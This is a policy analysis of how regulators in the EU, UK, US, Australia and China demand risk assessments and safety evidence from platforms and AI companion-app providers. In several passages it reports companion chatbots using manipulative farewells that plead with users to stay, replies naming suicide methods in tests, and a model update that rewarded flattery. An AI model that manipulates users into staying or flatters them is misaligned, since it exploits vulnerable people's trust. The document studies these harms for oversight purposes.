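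Enforcement of the Act began with duties that are easier to check than the quality of a risk assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, a defective public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access. To punish a company for a poor risk assessment, the Commission would have to show that a reasonable company would have found or reduced a risk that the accused company did not. A missing assessment is much easier to prove, as in the 2024 case against TikTok.

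### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in Spain and France. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, according to EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards* (2024). The European Commission worried that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. It asked TikTok for the risk assessment that should have preceded the launch, and TikTok did not produce it in time.

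The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 22 April and threatened to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards programme. IRIS Merlin's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that TikTok suspended the rewards itself almost at once. On 5 August, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and never to launch another that got around the withdrawal (European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024)). The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the Act, according to Tech Monitor (2024). The Commission could fine TikTok for breaking either commitment without first proving that the rewards were harmful.

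This is arguably the most successful of the platform cases. A duty to explain stopped a specific feature within weeks, before it spread to the rest of the EU. Because the duty applied before launch, the Commission did not have to wait for evidence that users had been harmed. The Commission could also threaten a suspension that would take effect long before any court ruled on a fine.

But the case is weak evidence about whether risk assessments improve products. TikTok got into trouble because it had no assessment ready, and a superficial one delivered on time might have kept the rewards running for months. The Commission never had to decide whether the rewards were addictive, and nobody measured whether users were better off without them.

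TikTok also gave up very little, because the feature was new and available in only two countries, whereas endless scrolling and personalised recommendations are central to the main app. In February 2024 the Commission had opened a separate investigation that covered the main app's design, and it took two years to reach even a preliminary finding that the design broke the Act.

A regulator of companion apps could use the same approach for new features. Suppose the example app's provider wants to reward users for talking to their companion 30 days in a row. Before launching the feature, it would have to submit evidence, including a staged trial of the effects on sleep and on time with other people. If it launched without that evidence, the regulator could order it to switch the rewards off the same day. The regulator would still need people who could recognise a bad assessment, because otherwise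 providers would soon learn to submit bad ones.

### What Ofcom found in 104 risk assessments

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk that people in Britain will encounter illegal material. Services that children are likely to use must also assess risks to children. In 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the Act, collected 104 assessments and published its findings in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). According to the law firm Linklaters, 72 covered illegal content and 32 covered children, and they ran to more than 10,000 pages in total, or roughly 100 pages each.

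Many of the risk assessments were comprehensive and well written, but Ofcom found "notable issues". It told providers to cover every kind of harm, analyse their own features more carefully, show why they trusted their safeguards, use relevant evidence and make someone responsible. In 69 of the 104 assessments, the provider had not named the person responsible, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

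Some of the risk ratings also looked too favourable. In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, complains that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. A low rating can be correct, and a campaigning charity has reason to stress the worst examples. But techUK, a trade association, also describes widespread gaps in how providers documented and justified their risks, including missing evidence. The law firm Wiggin notes that Ofcom now expects providers to justify "low" and "negligible" ratings with evidence, particularly when several risk factors suggest a higher risk.

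Ofcom had substantive concerns about 11 providers and asked five to reconsider their risk ratings, and all of them sent revised or additional material, according to *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a blog post by Resolver, a company that sells risk services. Ofcom offered Snap, the owner of Snapchat, a last chance to correct its assessment before a formal investigation. Snap submitted a new version in December 2025, and Ofcom closed the matter after finding "significant and meaningful change" in how the company assessed its risks (Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025)). This shows that a regulator can improve a risk assessment by objecting to it, but not that Snapchat became safer for its users.

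Ofcom disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request that three providers neither met the first deadline, in March 2025, nor asked for more time. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. By December Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services and issued three fines, for various breaches of the Act (MLex, *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report*, 2025).

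The second year of risk assessments is a better test than the first of whether the exercise changes the products themselves, because Ofcom could compare the two years' assessments with what changed on each service. In April 2026 Ofcom sent formal requests to 30 providers for more than 70 assessments, due by 31 July, and it has said it will act against those that have not made the necessary improvements. Providers must also update an assessment before they make any significant change to a service, according to Ofcom (2026).

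4chan refused to pay. Together with another American site, it had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing among other things that the demands violated its right to free speech. American companies have had more success with that argument against US states.

### Why US courts object to compelled opinions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from government orders to speak as well as orders to be silent. How strictly a court examines such an order depends on the kind of speech involved.

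- If the government requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a commercial product or service, the court applies a lenient test.
- For other commercial speech, the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.
- For most other compelled speech, the court applies strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it, and few laws survive.

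In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online businesses to write an impact assessment for every service that children were likely to use. A business had to consider eight factors, including whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content and whether it had features that prolong use. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children used the service. The state could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential.

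NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2024). The court reasoned that a business cannot estimate the risk that children will see harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. In the court's example, a pupil researches eating disorders for school and then sees more posts about them. The business would have to judge which of those posts could hurt a child, and then protect children from them. The judges saw this as making companies censor speech for the state.

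California argued that the assessments were confidential and merely encouraged companies to manage data carefully. The court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the compelled speech. It applied strict scrutiny and suggested less restrictive measures, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and enforcing existing criminal laws.

The judges did not reject every risk assessment. They contrasted the children's law with a California privacy rule that requires companies to report facts, namely how many people ask them to delete or correct personal data. They also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". In a footnote, they left open whether a state could require an assessment limited to features that prolong children's use, or to the collection of sensitive data. The footnote matters for companion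 apps because a character that pleads with users to stay is a feature that prolongs use.

Three weeks later the same court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled on a California content moderation law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law required social networks to report twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged and removed in each category. California called this a transparency measure about a product. The court held that a company's view of what counts as hate speech is an opinion on a contested political subject, even if the company has already written that view into its policies. It also held that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

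The requirement to report counts failed along with the requirement to report definitions, because the law organised the counts by the same contested categories. Requiring a number can raise the same problem as requiring an opinion if a company has to make a controversial judgement to produce it. The court suggested that a state might instead ask whether a company moderates certain categories, or ask for a sample of removed posts without the reasons, but it did not promise that either would be lawful. It also did not decide whether the state could require a company to describe in general how it moderates content.

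Both rulings came at an early stage, when the court had to decide only whether the companies were likely to win. Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. Goldman (2024), a law professor who had filed a brief in the NetChoice case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the ruling would help invalidate other compulsory risk assessments, including some for AI. The court, however, said it was "misguided" to fear that its ruling necessarily threatened other assessment schemes.

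### Later rulings

The children's impact assessments were still blocked in March 2026, when the same judges ruled on other parts of the law (Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026)). They lifted the block on the requirement to estimate users' ages because NetChoice had not shown that it was unconstitutional in most cases. The ban on "dark patterns", designs that undermine a user's choices, stayed blocked because its reference to anything "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being did not make clear what companies had to avoid. The case then returned to the lower court, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley (*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026)). A law against manipulative farewells would probably be safer from a similar challenge if it described the forbidden tactics, such as implying that the user's departure will hurt the character.

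A ruling about drug prices was more favourable to regulators. Oregon requires a manufacturer to report when it raises the price of certain drugs by 10% or more in a year. The report must cover costs, revenue and profit, and include a narrative explanation of the increase. In August 2025, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a different panel of the Ninth Circuit found that the report was commercial speech and that the requirement passed the middle test. One of the three judges disagreed in part: he accepted the duty to report several of the figures, such as prices and revenue, but would have struck down the duty to explain pricing strategy.

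| Law | What companies had to report | How the court classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's children's design code | Whether a service could expose children to harm, with a plan to reduce it | Opinion on controversial issues | Probably unconstitutional |
| California's content-moderation law | How the company defines hate speech and similar categories, with counts for each | Opinion on controversial issues | Probably unconstitutional |
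| Oregon's drug-price law | Prices, costs and profits, with reasons for an increase | Commercial speech about a product | Upheld against the free-speech challenge |

The Oregon ruling may not last. The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a reporting rule should face only the middle test if it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), which uses the case's new name. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), who works for a legal group that opposes the Oregon law, explains in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term and that the request signals interest in the case.

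Maryland's children's design law also requires impact assessments, the first of which were due in April 2026. NetChoice argues that the law forces websites to "engage in self-criticism", according to Biometric Update. In November 2025 a federal judge let NetChoice's challenge proceed but left the law in force (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland ‘Kids Code’* (2025)). MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he let NetChoice add another claim and had still not decided whether the law was constitutional. Maryland is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts could rule differently on the same kind of duty.

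### What a US state could still require in a safety case

A safety case contains facts, such as the number of simulated crisis conversations in which the example app named a method of suicide. It also contains the provider's opinions, such as that the app is acceptably safe and that its list of hazards is complete enough. A state requirement to write a full safety case could therefore face the same objection as California's requirement to write impact assessments.

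The objection may be weaker for companion apps. California's law made companies judge what other people had posted, whereas a companion's replies come from the provider's own product. A court could treat an explanation of those replies like a drug company's explanation of its prices. But in the 2024 ruling on impact assessments, the court said that a company's opinions about its services are not commercial speech merely because it earns money from them. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, and the judge in the Setzer case left that question open.

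A cautious legislature could ask for the facts behind each claim and draw the conclusion itself.

| Question that asks for an opinion | Request for facts |
|---|---|
| Does your app attract vulnerable users? | How many users did your age check classify as under 18, and how many did your crisis detector flag? |
| Could its replies harm someone in distress? | In how many of these 3,000 test conversations did a reply name a method of suicide or tell the user not to seek help? |
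| Does it make people dependent? | How did 20,000 randomly chosen users answer these two survey questions? |
| Is its design manipulative? | After how many of 1,000 goodbyes did the character ask the user to stay? |
| Is your monitoring adequate? | On what dates did you change the model, and which tests did you run first? |

The counts in the X case show why the wording matters. Asking about "harmful emotional content" would require a provider to decide what is harmful, whereas two people can usually agree on whether a reply named a method of suicide. Requests for such specific facts still compel speech, so the state would have to defend them, but courts would be more likely to apply one of the more lenient tests.

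The state should also decide in advance which answers it will publish. Oregon's law allows the state to publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. By May 2020 manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and the state has never published information that a company claimed was a trade secret. A companion-app provider could claim that its failure rates are trade secrets too.

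This approach gives up much of what makes a safety case useful. If the provider supplies only numbers, the regulator has to work out what could go wrong, which numbers to ask for and whether they show that the product is safe, even though the provider knows the product best. The regulator can easily miss a hazard that the provider's engineers already know about. It could reduce this risk by demanding incident records and complete test logs, which are factual even when they reflect badly on the provider.

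A state could also make the safety case optional and offer something in return, such as less frequent inspections. California argued something similar in court, pointing out that companies that completed their impact assessments got 90 days to correct other violations. The court was not persuaded, because the law required the assessments anyway. The offer would be easier to defend if providers could legally decline it, but those with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so.

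The First Amendment does not restrict what Ofcom or the European Commission may demand under their own laws, so a provider that operates in several countries may have to write a full argument for one regulator and report only numbers to another. A US state might not be allowed to demand a copy of the European version, because the court in the X case protected the company's opinions even though the company had already written them down.

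## What regulators have demanded of companion apps

Regulators in Australia, China, the United States and Europe have begun to demand explanations from companion-app providers too. The fullest published answers come from Australia, where the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned four providers in October 2025. Most of the other demands are newer, and several have not yet taken effect.

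### Four providers answer eSafety

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Each company had to describe how, between July and September 2025, it had protected children from pornography, sexual exploitation and material that encourages self-harm. The questions covered age checks, staff, training data, red-teaming (testers' attempts to provoke bad replies) and the tools that screen users' messages and the app's replies. eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

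| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Referred users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screened users' messages for self-harm | On all models | On some models | On half its models | On none |
| Error rates of its tools | No figure | "High", "medium" or "low" | No longer recorded, or unknown | None |
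| Confirmed reports about self-harm in three months | 642 | 28 | 2 | None counted |

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app-store ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 2% had used a companion app meant for adults, which would be about 50,000 children nationally.

Character.AI had 37 safety workers, including 11 contracted moderators, for more than 20 million monthly users, or about one for every 540,000 users. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work.

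The replies about error rates are the most revealing. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi said figures for some tools had been available more than a year earlier, but it no longer recorded them. Character.AI said its methods did not translate into an error rate, but it listed "precision and recall measurement" among them. Recall is also called sensitivity, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A company that measures both already has the figures P5 requires. Character.AI may have given them to eSafety privately, since the published report is a summary.

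The counts of confirmed reports are hard to compare because each company counted breaches of its own terms of service. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so it had no self-harm breaches to count.

eSafety did not test any of the answers, and its report contains contradictions that a test could have settled. It lists Chai among the apps that did not refer users to help. Elsewhere it quotes Chai's statement that a special model answered messages about self-harm with "resources and de-escalation". Someone with a few test accounts could have found out which was true in an afternoon. One passage also has Nomi leaving 17% of its models without a check on replies about self-harm, while another puts the share at 83%.

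A true answer can also be uninformative. Character.AI said it screened the replies of all its relevant models for self-harm, yet its characters later did badly in the Singapore tests of crisis conversations. The app may have changed in between, but an app can clearly have a filter and still fail often. For adults, Character.AI used a list of terms to trigger referrals, and the list would probably miss a euphemism such as "the long trip".

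In November 2026, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant argued that companies' assurances cannot show whether safeguards work and that regulators need the power and skill to examine the systems directly, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

### Why the apps changed

All four companies made or promised changes around the time of the inquiry. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for users under 18. Chai ended free access in Australia, Nomi promised further age assurance, and Chub AI blocked Australian users. eSafety called these positive developments, though their cause is less clear.

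The report dates the block to 1 October, 15 days before the notice. If those dates are right, the notice cannot have caused Chub AI's withdrawal, though earlier contact with eSafety may have played a part. Before it withdrew, Chub AI had told Australians who searched for some restricted characters, "Please use a VPN", a tool that hides a user's location, so some of them may have kept using the service.

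When Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it was under pressure from families' lawsuits and an FTC inquiry as well as the Australian notice.

Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026. Most of Australia's new Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March. They require companion chatbots to provide crisis information and either to check ages or to stop generating sexually explicit material. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The timing suggests that the binding codes influenced Chai more than eSafety's questions did. But requiring a subscription doesn't verify age, since a teenager with a bank card can still pay.

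Publicity is the weakest explanation for these changes because most of them came before the report, although the companies knew that eSafety could publish their answers. The notice more plausibly explains some smaller improvements. After the period it covered, Nomi added a hidden instruction telling every character to refuse to encourage self-harm, and Chai began redirecting messages about certain harms. Both companies had just had to answer questions on those subjects. But they may have planned these improvements anyway, and they had good reason to tell the regulator about them.

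A researcher could separate the effect of the codes from the effect of a notice by looking at companion apps that came under the codes but received no notice. If those apps changed just as much as the apps that received one, the notice had little additional effect.

Australia went further on 25 November 2026, when its parliament passed a "digital duty of care" that makes technology companies responsible for preventing harm (Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026). The lower house had extended the bill to chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people (Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). The first powers to take effect concern fake nude images and removal notices, so the law's effect on companion apps is still unknown.

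### China's safety assessments

China has had rules specifically for companion services since 15 July 2026. They apply to services that simulate a personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains when a provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator:

- before it launches such a service or adds companion features to an existing one
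- when new technology significantly changes the service
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users
- when the service may endanger national security or the public interest.

The national regulator can also specify other circumstances. The example app has 20 times the monthly threshold.

The assessment must cover how the provider handles training data, recognises and responds to users in extreme distress, protects children and elderly people, deals with complaints and fixes major safety problems. It must also report the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. These figures come closer to P1 than anything eSafety asked for.

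The rules also bar providers from inducing emotional dependence or offering virtual partners or family members to minors. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This would rule out most of the manipulative farewells described earlier, including the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say.

A provider must also contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when it detects that the user's life is in danger. A provider that acted on every alert from the detector described earlier, which raised nearly 20,000 false alarms a week, would needlessly frighten thousands of families. The assessment must describe how the provider identifies such situations, but Latham & Watkins do not mention a requirement to report how often the provider gets this wrong.

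Provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year. If a provider has not done an assessment, the regulator can order one and inspect the premises. App stores must verify that an app has completed its assessment and filings before listing it, and must act against apps that break the rules. As with new drugs, the product stays off the market if the company does nothing. But a store can easily confirm that a report exists without knowing whether the report is good.

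The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. If the regulator discovers one false claim in ten, even the maximum fine of $30,000 deters only lies worth less than $3,000 to the company. An order to stop the service or removal from app stores is a much more serious threat.

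There is little public evidence yet of how this works in practice. Latham & Watkins's account, written a week before the rules took effect, mentions no duty to publish the assessments. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many providers have filed, how many reports the provinces have sent back, and whether any store has removed an app, but none of this seems to be public.

The rules also exclude services such as work assistants and question-answering tools when they don't offer ongoing emotional interaction. A pupil who uses a general chatbot for homework and then starts talking to it about feeling lonely may therefore be using a product whose provider never had to file.

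### California's count of referrals

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless the provider has a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the provider must publish the details.

From July 2027, providers must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish the data.

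The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the example app refers every user its detector flags. It would make 22,670 referrals a week by the earlier figures, or about 1.2 million a year. If the detector got worse and found only 50% of people in crisis instead of 90%, it would miss 1,500 people a week rather than 300, five times as many. But the number of referrals would fall by only about 5%, because most of them were false alarms, so a reader of the annual report would hardly notice the problem.

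The state could learn more by asking how many people in a checked sample were in crisis and how many of them the detector found.

### SB 1119 and AB 2023

In 2026 California legislators proposed two stronger bills, both of which at first required annual risk assessments and independent audits. SB 1119 became law on 10 September, according to CalMatters (2026). AB 2023 went to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), and the legislative session ended without a final vote on it.

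Legislators dropped the annual assessment from SB 1119 before passing it. Under the final law, from July 2027 a provider must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. This suits a product that changes often, but an unchanged app could go years without a new assessment while its users change. AB 2023 would have kept the annual assessment and required providers to consider data from actual use and differences between age groups.

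SB 1119 requires the assessment to summarise how the provider evaluated each kind of harm the law covers and what it found. A provider that used only public tests must explain why it ran no others. This requirement is sensible because a company can tune its app to a known test.

The covered harms include physical harm, financial harm and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". A provider might argue that this wording excludes replies that would hurt only a child who was already depressed. A court may disagree, but the wording gives providers a reason to test with personas less vulnerable than their real users.

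A bigger gap is that providers of apps that officially exclude children do not have to write the risk assessment. They must determine users' ages, chiefly from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, and publish a short description of how they do it. The example app's provider could comply by checking the signal, and would then have no duty to assess the risks to any of its 60,000 under-age users whom the signal misclassified as adults.

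The law also sets detailed rules for apps that admit children. Memory and push notifications are off by default, and use is limited to an hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or suggesting that the child needs to return often. These rules are easier to check than a general duty to avoid dependence.

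Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for each affected by an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $5 million, more than 160 times China's largest fine. Children who suffer actual harm from violations of many of these rules can also sue. The law may still face a challenge over compelled speech, because it requires the provider to judge what could harm a child.

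### Who may read the audits

SB 1119 requires the first independent audit by January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and further audits every two years. It also requires an audit before any major change that the provider's own assessment shows would increase the risk to children, which gives the provider an incentive to conclude that the risk has not increased.

The provider keeps the full report and sends a summary to California's attorney general within 30 business days. An officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a "high-level summary" on the provider's website within 90 days.

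The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the provider may first make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy. The office must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law. An earlier version of the bill would have sent every full report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual overview. Under the final version, the attorney general may need grounds for suspicion before seeing the report, even though the report is the most likely source of those grounds.

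The law contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. Both versions have the same rules on who may read the report, but only the version that applies without AB 1405 requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Until 2032, the audits are compulsory only for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That probably exempts every company whose main product is a companion app, including the four that eSafety questioned. The auditors will mostly examine the makers of general chatbots. Many children use these chatbots for companionship, but the dedicated companion apps did considerably worse than most of them in the Singapore tests.

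### Europe's proposed rule on dependence

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law to protect minors online (European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can reach. Providers would have to assess risks before launch, monitor them afterwards, and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The Commission has invited feedback, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

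The proposal would close the gap that California left for adults-only apps. According to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), the proposal's duties apply unless the provider has used age assurance to establish that the user is over 18. An age rating in an app store would not be enough. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce the rules for chatbots.

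Roeingh objects that Article 14 requires providers to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependence, even though nobody has clearly defined the line between the two. The two-part definition of emotional dependence used earlier would help after launch, but before then no user has had months to become dependent. The provider would therefore have to argue from earlier versions, short trials and features known to keep people talking, such as a character that gets upset when a child leaves.

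Monitoring after launch is therefore essential for this hazard, yet the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from it. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company the size of Nomi would probably qualify, in which case it would have to predict dependence but would not have to check whether its prediction was right.

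Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how providers train their models. A provider that examined only its app's features could therefore miss a training signal that rewards flattery, like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions covered how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, inform parents, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots.

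The question about money has no counterpart in the Australian notices. The answer could show whether a company pays its product team for the behaviour its safety team is trying to reduce.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from these orders as of early December 2026. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. It can use what it learns from such orders in an enforcement case before it publishes anything.

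The FTC began a separate inquiry in 2026. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. This inquiry concerns AI risks more broadly and is not the outcome of the companion study.

Members of Congress have also proposed laws. A House bill from July 2026 would make chatbot developers regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence, according to Whitford's *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill* (2026). The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from June, would require independent audits and parental settings.

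### Patchwork rules, trade secrets and small firms

Companies that operate in several places object to having to follow different rules in each. The example app's provider might have to file an assessment in China when it reached 100,000 monthly users, write another in California before a major update, and predict dependence for the EU, with different definitions for each.

However, providers could give different regulators much of the same evidence. A set of 3,000 simulated crisis conversations in English is as useful to a regulator in Sydney as to one in Sacramento. SB 1119 already accepts a risk assessment or audit prepared under another law if its scope is substantially similar. The objection is stronger against design rules, because a provider may apply the strictest rule everywhere to avoid maintaining several versions. A national US standard would help with that, but blocking state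 laws before Congress has passed one would leave most US providers with little to explain to regulators.

Ambrose objects to uniform rules on different grounds, arguing that families and children differ. Parental controls can reflect those differences better than a ban. But they do little for a child whose parents don't know about the app, and nothing for an adult. Parents also can't learn from the controls whether the crisis detector works, so controls and the explanations that regulators compel serve different purposes.

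Providers can reasonably keep some details secret. If a company published its list of blocked words, users could avoid those words and rivals could copy the list. eSafety withheld sensitive information from its report partly to protect public safety. But a filter's miss rate reveals almost nothing about how the filter works. Oregon's experience with drug companies suggests that if the law lets companies decide what counts as a trade secret, they will apply the label to a great deal of information. A regulator could instead define in advance which figures a provider may never withhold.

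Complying is hardest for small firms. A team of seven cannot answer a long legal notice, commission an audit and run the product without neglecting something. If the burden is too heavy, a small firm may withdraw from the country, as Chub AI did, and users who found comfort in its app will lose it.

California bases exemptions on revenue and Europe bases them on company size, but neither is a good measure of danger. China's user threshold is a better guide to how many people a failure could harm, although China also requires providers of any size to complete an assessment before launch. Instead of exempting small firms, regulators could give them a shorter list of questions and the shared tests suggested earlier. A small firm that cannot say how often its filter misses encouragement of self-harm needs that help more than a large company does.

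### What regulators have not asked

The table compares each instrument with the six premises. It omits AB 2023 because the bill did not become law. The KIDS Act is still a proposal.

| Instrument | P1: users and uses | P2: complete hazard list | P3: harm is rare | P4: effects on users | P5: safeguards work | P6: monitoring and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety notices | Age checks | No | Whether testers look for harm | No | Error rates of tools | Staff and user reports |
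| China's measures | User numbers, hours and ages | No | No rate required | Hours of use; inducing dependence is banned | Crisis detection and response | Major problems and how the provider fixed them |
| SB 243 | No | No | No | No | Protocols and number of referrals | Annual count |
| SB 1119 | Ages | No | Test results, for children | Severe psychological harm to children | Tests of safeguards, in audits of large firms | New assessment before major changes |
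| KIDS Act | Ages | No specific test | General risk assessment | Designs likely to create dependence | General risk assessment | Monitoring, except by small firms |
| FTC orders | Intended audience and age limits | No | How companies test | How companies measure harm | How companies reduce harm | How companies monitor harm |

No regulator yet asks for evidence that the hazard list is complete. Most supply their own list, and a provider can answer every question on it without mentioning a danger the regulator had not thought of. eSafety, for example, did not ask in its notices about characters that plead with users to stay. It would help if regulators also asked providers which other harms they had found and how they had looked for them.

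Regulators pay more attention to P4, but mostly as something to prohibit or predict. None of the instruments requires a provider to compare its users with similar people who don't use the app, or to commit to a limit on how many users may become dependent. A provider can therefore declare its design unlikely to create dependence without asking users whether they have tried to cut down.

Regulators' questions about P6 are similarly incomplete. They ask whether a company monitors its product, but not what result would make it withdraw an update or who could order the withdrawal.

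Most of the demands for evidence also concern children. This is understandable, since children are more vulnerable and laws protecting them are easier to pass. But 97% of the example app's users are adults, and in California its provider would have to report little more to the state about them than an annual count of referrals.
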